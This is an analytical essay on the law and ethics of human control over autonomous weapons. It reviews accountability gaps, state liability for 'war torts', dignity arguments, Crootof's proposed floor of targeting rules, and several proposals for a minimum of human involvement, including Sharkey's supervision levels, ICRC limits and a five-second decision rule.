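A programmer and a commander may both help to cause deaths by an autonomous weapon, but Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that neither is guilty of a war crime without intent, knowledge or recklessness. Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But this requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because it cannot act wilfully. The superior must also have had effective control, and a commander cannot punish a weapon and may be unable to stop one that reacts faster than a person. Finally, the superior must have had some reason to know of the danger. Crootof argues that merely knowing that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable should not count as a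 warning, since commanders also know that any soldier might commit a crime.

Human control does not close this gap for true accidents, so step 4 fails in the case that matters most. Crootof notes that a weapon may do something terrible even when it is well tested and its operator has good information and proper training. Investigators could then name the person in control, but a court could not convict that person. Requiring control would make some other violations easier to prosecute, because an operator who saw signs of a cruise ship and consciously took the risk may be reckless, while one who had no means of checking is not.

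Heller argues that the gap in criminal liability isn't specific to machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank commits no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent, and the soldier's commander is not liable either. He thinks autonomous weapons should be judged by whether they would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

Bo replies that nobody can make this comparison properly without statistics on human targeting errors, and that nobody should accept the existing gap as a standard. She suspects that militaries often use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout a targeting process. She also worries about who will take the blame. In aviation, people kept holding pilots responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon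 or an AI targeting system, so we can only guess how courts would divide the blame.

Lawyers have proposed several ways of closing the gap. One is to make negligence a war crime. Crootof opposes this because fatal accidents are so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal, and prosecutions would either look political or never happen. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt command responsibility by treating software as a "digital subordinate", but judges would have to explain how a subordinate that cannot act wilfully has committed a crime.

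Crootof proposes making states pay for "war torts", serious violations of the laws of war for which a state is responsible, whether or not any individual is guilty. The idea draws on tort law, the branch of domestic law that compensates people for wrongful injuries. Modern tort law developed when the machines of the Industrial Revolution began injuring strangers by accident. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which victims need not prove that anyone was at fault. The state that launched the vessel would owe compensation for the cruise ship even if no one went to prison.

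One event could be both a war crime and a war tort. Crootof's example is Captain Wirz, whom the Union tried over conditions in a Confederate prison camp during the American Civil War. If he did his best with what he had, the Confederacy should have paid and he should not have been treated as a criminal. If he enjoyed torturing prisoners, he deserved punishment, and the Confederacy could still have been responsible for the conditions.

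Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation cannot replace criminal trials, because payment repairs harm but does not condemn a wrongdoer as punishment does. This is a good objection to abolishing the trials, but Crootof wants to keep them. States also may not need new law. Pacholska argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) that military AI raises no unique problems under the existing law of state responsibility. Crootof mostly objects to how that law is enforced, since states have built courts to try individuals but few effective ways of holding one another to account. In a later article, also called *War Torts* (2022), she adds that nobody is liable for civilian harm that is unintended and lawful, and extends her proposal beyond autonomous weapons.

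If states adopted war torts, the accountability argument for human control would weaken. The state would owe the same compensation whether a person or a machine had selected the target, so the argument would rest only on the wish to punish someone.

### A person to decide about a life

The moral agency argument concerns human dignity rather than errors:

1. Killing a person is compatible with their dignity only if whoever decides to do it can appreciate the value of a life.
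2. Machines cannot appreciate this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human decides whether that person should die.
4. A human must therefore make the decision.

The dignity argument would rule out even a weapon that never hit a civilian, because enemy soldiers have dignity too. Heyns, the former UN expert, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision". The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even enemies must treat each other as persons, and that this relationship is missing if nobody decides whether the target lives.

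The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing such a weapon to a lion, which does nothing disrespectful when it hunts. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she reduces killing to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who has established that an enemy is a lawful target can still consider sparing him, which is not part of what a machine does if it only checks lawfulness.

Heller rejects step 3 because he thinks a weapon does not decide anything. It follows a rule such as "fire if the camera image matches a stored image with more than 95% probability", and the people who wrote the rule and launched the weapon decided to kill whoever fits it. Sparrow himself accepts that the relationship he cares about might hold between the officer who launches the weapon and the people it kills.

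The ICRC makes a version of the argument that avoids this reply. It says that a person's intent should be directly linked to the outcome of an attack, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. Heller answers that armed forces have attacked this way for decades. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells instead of aiming at a particular target. The torpedo is a weak comparison for land warfare, because a submarine is almost certainly military, while a person in a town may well be a civilian. Barrage fire is a closer comparison, but the fact that armed forces have long used it doesn't show that attacking this way respects the people killed.

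Heller also thinks that step 1 would condemn too much. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below, and he doubts that the crew appreciates the significance of their deaths any more than a commander who activates an autonomous weapon does. He quotes a drone pilot who compared killing people to squashing an ant. A defender of the dignity view could accept that much of modern warfare is wrong, or say that the crew at least had the chance to think about what it was doing.

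The argument would forbid these weapons even if they saved many civilians. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to machines that cannot act for the right reasons, yet they concede that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well override their objection. In an earlier report with other colleagues, Amoroso held instead that no improvement in performance could override dignity. Heller admits that he cannot refute this view, because people either accept its premise or they do not.

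### Whether soldiers meet the standard

Heller's broadest complaint is that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Human Rights Watch, for example, describes children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their mother looks on in fear. It expects a human to understand the scene and a machine to misread it. Heller changes the example so that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, the children are 15-year-old boys, and there is fighting all around. He thinks this soldier would very likely make a serious mistake.

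He supports this with laboratory experiments. Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed participants pictures of Black and white men holding either guns or harmless objects such as phones and wallets, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. Participants mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was Black or white, but needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. In a similar experiment, American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing the faces of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. Nobody in these experiments was in danger, so the results show a bias but not how often soldiers make such errors in combat.

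This undermines the assumption that a human involved in an attack exercises good judgement, but it doesn't show that a machine would do better. Heller offers less evidence about machines. He cites a Chinese company's software that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Recognising a jacket in a product photograph is very different from recognising a uniform through smoke. Heller concedes that the weapons of 2023 lacked common sense, but predicts that weapons will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

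Bo adds that replacing the soldier does not remove human bias, because people choose and label the examples that train the software. Like Article 36, she distinguishes a program's output from a legal judgement.

Heller's tired recruit is a problem for the dignity argument too. A soldier who fires by reflex has not appreciated the value of anyone's life, so having a human pull the trigger does not satisfy the argument unless somebody has deliberated.

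### What each reason requires of a weapon

People who accept only the fail-safe argument require a weapon to give its supervisor enough time, a clear view of what it is about to attack and a means of stopping it, but they do not require a person to approve each attack. A Phalanx in automatic mode could satisfy them if its crew could recognise a friendly aircraft and stop the gun in time. Otherwise, the gun would need limits on where it operates. They would object to sending a Harpy on a long search if nobody could recall it, however carefully an officer had thought about the launch.

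The accountability argument requires a responsible person, but that person need not be able to stop the attack. An officer could learn the Harpy's limits and then authorise its use, leaving a record of what he or she knew and ordered. Heller expects the digital logs of autonomous weapons to help prosecutors in such cases. This would satisfy the accountability argument, but it would not protect people near a radar that the enemy had moved.

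The moral agency argument requires a person to make a deliberate decision before anyone dies. The operator of a fire-and-forget missile can do this by choosing a particular tank and accepting that its crew will be killed, even though nobody can recall the missile. An analyst who approves a name suggested by software after a few seconds has not made such a decision, even if the software was right. The argument also has little bearing on a gun that shoots down missiles, since they have no one aboard.

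Amoroso and Tamburrini want every weapon to meet all of these requirements, so they propose strict human control by default, with exceptions only where states agree on them. Someone who accepts just one of the three arguments can accept a weaker minimum. A government that cares only about accountability could accept an officer's signature and a good log, and one that cares only about errors could remove the supervisor wherever tests showed that supervisors caught no errors.

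## The laws of war as a limit on how control may be defined

Crootof proposes, as a minimum, that no interpretation of "meaningful human control" may weaken the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. This limit does not set an amount of human involvement, so a state could respect it while requiring a great deal of involvement or hardly any.

Her argument has four steps:

1. The phrase "meaningful human control" is vague, and lists of conditions do not make it precise.
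2. The vagueness is useful, because states can agree on a principle now and settle its content later.
3. Some readings would forbid weapons that put fewer civilians or soldiers at risk than the alternatives do.
4. The three targeting rules must therefore limit every reading.

### The case for a vague rule

States could sincerely endorse meaningful human control and still mean different things by it. One might mean approving each attack, another being able to veto attacks, and a third only writing the weapon's program. Some writers conclude that, because no state has opposed the principle, it already binds all states as customary law, which arises from what states do and accept rather than from a treaty. If they are right, states already have a duty but disagree about what it requires.

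Crootof thinks international law often begins with a loose phrase that states define later. States first agreed that everyone has a right to life, and only later considered what that meant for abortion and capital punishment. A loose phrase can also cover weapons that nobody foresaw. Her precedents are the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both clearly prohibit extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest. She suggests that states could also apply a ban on weapons nobody can meaningfully control in their legal reviews of new weapons, and that their decisions would gradually make the phrase more concrete.

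One of her examples also shows a drawback of vague rules. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were inherently indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not. The general rule could not settle the dispute. Campaigners got their ban only through a 1997 treaty that names anti-personnel mines, and the United States has not joined it. A vague rule about control may likewise help least with the most disputed weapons. States also publish few of their weapons reviews, so a shared understanding of the rule would emerge slowly.

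Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, say the "constructive ambiguity" of "meaningful human control" attracted governments that would not discuss a ban, but they call the requirement "little more than an empty box". The chair's report on the 2015 UN talks, which Crootof cites, records a concern that using the phrase as a legal test could make existing targeting law less clear. Crootof addresses this concern by treating existing law as a floor, so that its clearer rules prevail.

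### Ordinary weapons that strict definitions would outlaw

Crootof most wants to exclude ICRAC's 2014 reading, which requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack. She borrows her historical examples from Horowitz and Scharre. A catapult's crew did not know everything about the place where the stone would land, and nobody can recall a rock after throwing it. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, adds anti-tank mines and long-range artillery. He calls some definitions a "ban in disguise" because their supporters present them as conditions for using autonomous weapons, although a weapon working without supervision could never meet them. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly describes it as paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then limit what they can do in order to satisfy a control requirement.

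Some supporters of meaningful human control do not accept this description. In a reply published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an early proponent writes that the original arguments never required physical control over a weapon, and that human control includes the procedures and doctrines that govern the weapon's use. The charge that meaningful human control is a disguised ban therefore fits some definitions much better than others.

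The catapult example shows that people have fought without meeting ICRAC's conditions, but a reformer may want to change how people fight. ICRAC could also apply its conditions only to weapons that select their own targets, which a catapult's rock does not do. That would exclude nearly all the historical examples. Crootof says only that many weapons would become unlawful if the conditions applied to all attacks.

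Automatic defences would still be a problem, because they do select targets, and requiring someone to think about each shot could be fatal to the crew. However, ICRAC makes an exception for guns such as the Phalanx, so the criticism applies to its three conditions but not to its whole position. The exception also supports Crootof, because it rests partly on the low risk to civilians, and she wants considerations of that kind to limit every definition.

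### The guided munition and the piloted bomber

In Crootof's main example, a commander must choose between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human crew. She argues that the munition is often better for both sides. The attackers stay far away, which spares them physical and psychological harm, and an accurate weapon needs less explosive force, which spares civilians. She gives no figures, so the numbers below are invented to show what the choice depends on.

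Suppose the target is an ammunition store at the edge of a town. A guided missile would kill one civilian, and a bomber with unguided bombs would kill five. Sometimes, though, a group of civilians walks up to the store while the weapon is on its way. Nobody can recall the missile, so it kills 30 more people. The bomber's crew sees the group and turns back, so no civilians die. If *p* is the chance that the group arrives, the expected number of civilian deaths is 1 + 30*p* for the missile and 5(1 − *p*) for the bomber, which are equal when *p* is 4/35, or about 11%. The defenders also have a 5% chance of shooting down the bomber and killing its crew of two, so the expected number of crew deaths is 0.1.

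| | Guided missile | Bomber with unguided bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths if *p* is 2% | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Expected civilian deaths if *p* is 20% | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Expected crew deaths | 0 | 0.1 |
| ICRAC | Forbidden: nobody can stop it after launch | Permitted only if being able to turn back before releasing the bombs is enough |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Permitted if the operator knows enough to ensure that the attack is lawful | Permitted on the same terms |
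| Article 36 | Probably permitted at 2%; doubtful at 20%, when facts known at launch may no longer hold | Permitted if the crew is well informed |

At 2%, a commander who follows ICRAC has to send the bomber, which kills 3.3 more civilians on average and puts two crew members in danger. The rule on precautions favours the missile, because attackers must choose the means that spares civilians where this is feasible. This is the kind of conflict Crootof has in mind. At 20%, the bomber kills three fewer civilians on average, and both ICRAC's conditions and the rule on precautions favour it.

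The same definition can therefore pass Crootof's test in one town and fail it in another. She writes that any definition that puts control ahead of safety "must be rejected outright", but she does not say whether one bad case is enough to reject it. If it is, almost every fixed rule would fail, since almost every rule does harm somewhere. If the test is the average over all attacks, it requires figures that nobody has. A more workable version would keep the definition but add an exception for cases where following it would endanger more civilians. But the person estimating *p* would often be the commander who wants to launch.

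The example also leaves out the choice not to attack. The laws of war never oblige a commander to destroy an ammunition store, so a commander who may not use the missile can comply by leaving the store alone. A strict definition leads to more civilian deaths only if the commander attacks anyway with a weapon that endangers civilians more. That is realistic for an important target, but a strict definition might stop an attack on a marginal one and prevent all the deaths it would have caused.

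A crew does not always see more than a missile operator does. In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, Merel Ekelhof, whose research on targeting draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes an F-16 mission to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch when the computer indicates a good moment. Satellite signals then help the bombs steer themselves. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does no legal analysis during the flight.

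That pilot would not notice civilians walking up to the ammunition store, so the strike would be expected to kill as many civilians as the missile would, and it would also endanger the pilot. Ekelhof concludes that the people who plan, approve and carry out a strike share control over it, and that looking only at the operator misses most of that control. Like Crootof, she warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

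The contrast between accurate munitions and piloted aircraft is also weak because the F-16 carries guided bombs. On a clear day, a crew that carried guided bombs and could still see the target and turn back would kill 1 − *p* civilians on average, fewer than the missile would for any *p* above zero. The remaining reason to prefer the missile would be the crew's safety.

### Soldiers' safety beside civilians' safety

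In her conclusion, Crootof rejects definitions that favour control "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians". She does not say whether the risk must increase for both groups or whether one is enough. At a *p* of 2%, sending the clear-day crew with guided bombs instead of the missile would save about 0.6 civilians but lose 0.1 crew members. If increased risk to soldiers is enough by itself, a military could use her floor to reject a definition that protects civilians.

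This would be a strange result, because the three rules she names as the floor protect civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, not an attacker's own troops. The best defence of her wording is that precautions need only be feasible, and militaries commonly consider the danger to their own forces when deciding what is feasible. But that makes the crew's safety one factor in applying the rule on precautions, so the floor need not list it separately.

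A narrower version avoids the problem by rejecting only definitions that endanger civilians, or that endanger soldiers without making any civilian safer. It would still rule out requiring a ship's crew to deliberate about each incoming missile on the open sea, but it would allow requiring a crew to take some risk to check for civilians.

### Whether autonomy reduces harm

Crootof moves from guided munitions to autonomous weapons by quoting her own earlier prediction that autonomous weapons will combine distance, accuracy and lethality in a new way, which may reduce the risk to civilians. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a guided missile is accurate if it hits the place a person chose, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target and can select the wrong one even if it never misses.

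Amoroso and Tamburrini see a further problem in weapons that search an area for a long time. The state still owes civilians a duty of care, but nobody acting for it can influence what happens. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, cites reports that autonomous drones have killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and, in July 2026, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. These deaths don't show whether piloted drones or artillery would have killed more civilians.

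The floor does not depend on the prediction. If an autonomous weapon endangers more civilians than the alternatives, a strict definition that excludes it passes the test. But with a new weapon, normally nobody knows whether it does, and Crootof does not say who has to prove what. If supporters of a strict definition must show that the weapon is more dangerous, their definition could not exclude an untested weapon. If the state that wants to use the weapon must show that it is safer, the outcome depends largely on testing, and ICRAC doubts that anyone can test for circumstances they did not anticipate.

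Wood, who cites Crootof's floor, thinks commanders can reduce this uncertainty by setting limits before launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but can't tell tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control over the rules can be enough, even if nobody can stop the weapon after launch.

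This would satisfy the floor as long as the commander's assumptions held until the weapon struck, but they may not hold, since some farmers harvest at night and an enemy can drive tanks into farming country. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and accepts that they need to take more precautions as the time between launch and impact grows. Amoroso and Tamburrini think control at the planning stage may be adequate for targets whose location is known in advance, but not for those a weapon comes across during its mission. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) goes further, arguing for a ban on all weapons with people out of the loop while accepting some with a person on the loop.

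### What a separate control requirement would add

If the three targeting rules always prevail, a requirement for human control may add little to them. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the requirement, and Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought. In the first, meaningful human control is only a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with the laws of war. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) addresses a similar question, namely what existing law requires of the person involved. For the first school, Crootof's floor is almost redundant, because interpreting the requirement in a way that weakened the targeting rules would defeat the requirement's purpose.

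The other school, which Horowitz and Scharre call "maximalist", treats control as an additional requirement, so that a weapon could be illegal even if its users obeyed every existing rule. Human Rights Watch takes such a position in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), which calls for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem such a rule would solve if a weapon already meets the existing ones.

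Crootof can answer that control and protection rarely conflict. An operator with more control can usually do more to spare civilians, so most control requirements would pass her test without being redundant. In the example of the ammunition store, the missile and the bomber are equally dangerous to civilians when *p* is about 11%, and a control requirement could determine which to use. It could also rule out a weapon whose users could not estimate *p*.

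The addition might be small for some militaries. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in effect, though in scattered pieces, and that it should be the explicit standard for using AI in targeting. In the UN talks, the requirement has moved towards the maximalist view, at least on paper. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved human judgement and control from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part that sets out duties specific to autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) supports both parts, including a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit.

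### Reasons that do not concern harm

People who want human control for the sake of accountability or dignity may accept some extra risk to get it, but Crootof's test does not count those reasons. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog article, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people because machines should not decide who lives or dies. Someone who holds this view strictly would want the ban even if it led to more deaths. Under the floor, no one could achieve such a ban through a strict definition of "control".

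Crootof limits only how "meaningful human control" is interpreted, so states could still agree on a separate ban on weapons that target people, or adopt her war torts to compensate victims. With a separate ban, governments must defend its drawbacks openly instead of hiding them in a definition. This answer won't satisfy people who want the phrase itself to express more than legal compliance. Crootof notes that Article 36 prefers the word "meaningful" partly because it suggests human meaning and not something technical or bureaucratic.

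Another response is to measure definitions against more than the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed draft wording that refers to applicable international law in general, because this includes human rights law. Panama's delegate also supported the wording, saying that the laws of war are not the only law that applies in armed conflict, according to a United Nations transcript. If human rights law were included, the floor might cover some of the reasons that Crootof leaves out, but states would then argue about what that law requires in war.

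Crootof's limit does much less to exclude loose definitions of human control than strict ones. A state can count a weapon's original programming as human control without breaking the rules on targeting, as long as it still obeys those rules in each attack. The limit would stop the state from treating control as a substitute for distinction, proportionality or precautions, but it would not require the state to involve a person in the decision to fire.

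## Proposals for a minimum of human involvement

Crootof's limit does not guarantee a human role, so other writers have proposed separate rules that would. Such a rule can appeal even to someone who thinks that programming a weapon counts as controlling it. For example, some people worry that governments will go to war more readily if they can keep their own soldiers out of combat, and better control over the weapons would not remove that worry. The ICRC blog article *Autonomous control is human control* therefore raises the possibility of making a minimum of human involvement a requirement in its own right.

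The proposals differ mainly in whether they specify the operator's role, limit the weapon's targets and range, or set how many seconds must pass before it may fire.

### Levels of supervision

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who chairs ICRAC, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels:

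1. A person thinks about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets and a person picks which ones to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and the attack needs a person's approval.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it with nobody involved.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal and level 2 acceptable if the operator deliberates about each target. He rejects the other three, including level 3, where a weapon cannot fire until someone approves. His standard is therefore stricter than requiring a person in the loop.

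His reasons come from psychology. People think both automatically and deliberately, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the slower, deliberate thinking. Fast, automatic thinking settles on one interpretation, builds a story around it and ignores missing information. People loading rakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles. A man firing a gun may look like a fighter when he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. If the computer has already labelled him a target, the operator has to make a deliberate effort to consider that he might be shooting at a wolf.

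Sharkey cites an experiment in which Cummings tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate. Sharkey thinks level 4 is worse because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects. He gives the example of the American Patriot batteries that shot down a British and an American jet during the Iraq war, killing three people.

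However, the difference between levels 2 and 3 is small. Software that lists five targets and software that proposes the same five one after another give the operator nearly the same work. Sharkey warns that people tend to accept the top entry of a ranked list. An analyst with an hour to study a single proposal is at level 3, which he rejects, but could deliberate as carefully as he wants people to at level 2. Time and information seem to matter more than the level, and he covers those separately, in conditions close to the ones ICRAC published in 2014. His guidelines also omit ICRAC's earlier exception for defensive guns.

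Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, borrow the five levels with small changes but allow exceptions. Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed internationally on a lower level for a specific type of weapon and a specific use. Each exception would take the form of an if-then rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part would set the level. They suggest several guidelines for these exceptions:

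- Level 3 could be enough when people chose the targets during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed.
- Level 3 would be the minimum for attacking people, or objects with people inside, in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas.
- Level 4 would be acceptable only for purely defensive weapons, such as the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome.
- The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would count in favour of level 1 or 2.

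Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so restricted that a person has in effect chosen the target. If an operator fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, they count this as level 1, because the operator's order determines what the missiles will hit. They would not make an exception for a Brimstone missile that searches a defined area for something matching its stored signature.

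The default puts the burden on whoever wants less human control, but it makes the rule depend on negotiations. Until states agreed on an exception, a ship's crew could not lawfully use a Phalanx in automatic mode. If states negotiated under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, a single government could block an exception that a rival's navy needed. Navies would probably insist on their exceptions before accepting the default, and a powerful state could also demand one for its loitering drones. The final rules might then reflect bargaining power more than the reasons for human control.

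### Limits on targets, area and time

The ICRC (2021) starts from the weapon instead of the operator. It wants states to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- weapons designed or used to apply force against people

States would regulate all other autonomous weapons through a combination of limits. They could restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars or warships, and confine the weapons to places without civilians. They would limit how long a weapon operates, how large an area it operates in and how many strikes it can make. They would also require people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

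The restriction on targets exists because their legal status can change quickly. A military radar usually remains a lawful target from the weapon's launch to its impact. A civilian lorry that soldiers have borrowed stops being a lawful target when they return it, and an identical lorry on the next road may never have been one. People's status can change even faster, because a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains protection at once. The ICRC doubts that anyone could write a sensor profile that covers every way people surrender.

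A simple model shows why duration and area matter. Suppose a drone searches a valley for military vehicles, and civilian vehicles that match its target profile drive through at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one passes during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10). This is about 2% for a ten-minute search and about 59% for a nine-hour search, which is as long as the newer Harpy can fly. If the drone searches an area twice as large with the same density of traffic, the nine-hour figure rises to about 83%. The ICRC gives no maximum for time or area, so negotiators would still have to decide what risk is acceptable.

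The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) keeps this structure but is firmer in places. In 2021 the ICRC offered the absence of civilians as an example of a limit on where a weapon may be used, but its 2026 summary makes this the limit. The ICRC also holds that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. A commander cannot do that for a weapon that roams a province for a week, so this duty would itself force commanders to set narrow limits.

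The word "unpredictable" is likely to cause the most trouble. The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable, because their users do not know exactly what they will strike, so what the ban covers depends on how much unpredictability is too much. Scharre told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the recommendations, the debate would turn to what such terms meant and what kinds of human-machine interaction the rules required.

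The ban on targeting people also leaves a gap. It would not cover a weapon that targets tanks, because a tank is an object, even though the weapon would kill the crew. The ICRC considers the ethical problem most acute when people are the direct target. Someone who accepts the dignity argument could still ask why a soldier on foot is owed a human decision when a soldier inside a tank is not. The legal reason for the distinction is stronger, since a tank is easier to recognise as a lawful target than a person.

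Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes two similar prohibitions but adds a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because the duty applies to what states do rather than to a type of machine, it would also cover software used earlier in targeting, which the ICRC leaves aside. This closes a large loophole, but the duty relies on "meaningful human control", a disputed phrase that a minimum rule was supposed to make precise.

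### Five seconds to decide

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon carries out a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided Congress received notice. The rule would not apply to defences that must respond immediately.

The group cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which more time adds little. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. Drivers look at a familiar kind of scene for things they can see, such as the positions of other cars. An operator may have to find out whether a lorry is carrying shells or vegetables, which looking at its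 roof for longer would not reveal.

Five seconds also looks too short by the group's own account. The group writes that an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it in an engagement of ten seconds or less, so the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless. The Patriot crew that shot down the British jet had less than ten seconds.

The rule would hardly restrict the pace of attacks either. With a minimum of five seconds per target, an operator who handles one target at a time could approve at most 720 attacks an hour (3,600 ÷ 5), enough to finish a list of 600 targets in 50 minutes. Journalists have reported approvals of about 20 seconds in Gaza, which is four times the minimum. The figure of 720 assumes that the five-second windows cannot overlap, which the proposal does not specify. If the software displayed ten targets at once and the operator approved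 them all five seconds later, the maximum would be 7,200 an hour.

Time alone does not ensure understanding. Suppose 5% of the software's proposals are wrong and an operator needs two minutes with the original footage to recognise a wrong one. An operator who takes five seconds over each target would approve 36 wrong attacks an hour without breaking the rule. One who takes two minutes would review only 30 targets an hour, but could catch the one or two that were wrong.

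Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that operators need more than time. It also wants them to have training, an interface that shows the basis for each recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question the recommendations. Before awarding a contract, the Pentagon would have to obtain a record of the system's training data, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. The five-second requirement is easier to defend as a change to the default. Militaries could still leave people out, but they would have to qualify for an exclusion or explain themselves to Congress.

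The proposal is unclear about what happens if the operator does nothing. The group says it aims to make semi-autonomous weapons the norm, and these fire only with an operator's approval. But it also says the five seconds preserve a chance to intervene, which would fit a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. On Sharkey's scale, the first reading is level 3 and the second is level 4.

### Judgement before launch

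In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph published by the US Army War College in January 2026, Brennan Deveraux thinks the debate pays too much attention to the last moments of a strike. Deveraux (2026) wants the Pentagon to define the human judgement it expects from the planning of an attack to the investigation afterwards. His views are his own, not the Army's. He complains that the Pentagon's short directive on autonomy uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without stating what a commander must do before using an autonomous weapon.

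His answer has four parts:

- **Certification.** The people who plan for or operate the weapons complete special training, similar to the course for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes.
- **Authority.** Policy states which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that fly deep into enemy territory, while a battalion could release less controversial ones.
- **Restrictions.** Planners work through a checklist that covers the flight path, the area of attack, the permitted targets and how long the weapon may go without human contact.
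- **Accountability.** The military investigates unintended attacks and shares the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one it uses for aviation accidents.

Deveraux would count a certified staff's planning of a lawful attack as enough human judgement to launch the weapon, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. He treats missile defence separately, as teamwork between people and machines.

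This works best where the area contains only a lawful target. Deveraux cites a 2018 American paper about a weapon that can attack only inside an enemy headquarters complex. Which building it hits matters little, because an artillery commander could lawfully shell the whole complex.

Relying on human input at earlier stages works less well when the facts can change. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that such input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticised a similar Dutch approach because nobody can influence events after launch, which is also the objection to long searches. Deveraux's limit on time without human contact would reduce this problem, but he leaves the length of the limit to be set for each operation.

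Deveraux also revives the argument that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them and give them missions. He wants the Pentagon to define the loop so broadly that every weapon would count as under human control, so his definition cannot serve as a minimum. The certificates and checklists are more useful because a commander can fail to meet them.

### An attentive operator

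A person can follow a checklist or sit beside a stop button without thinking. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) therefore proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" human control for all military AI, not only autonomous weapons. A mindful operator concentrates on the decision and its context, and notices when tiredness, stress, prejudice or missing information makes a good decision unlikely.

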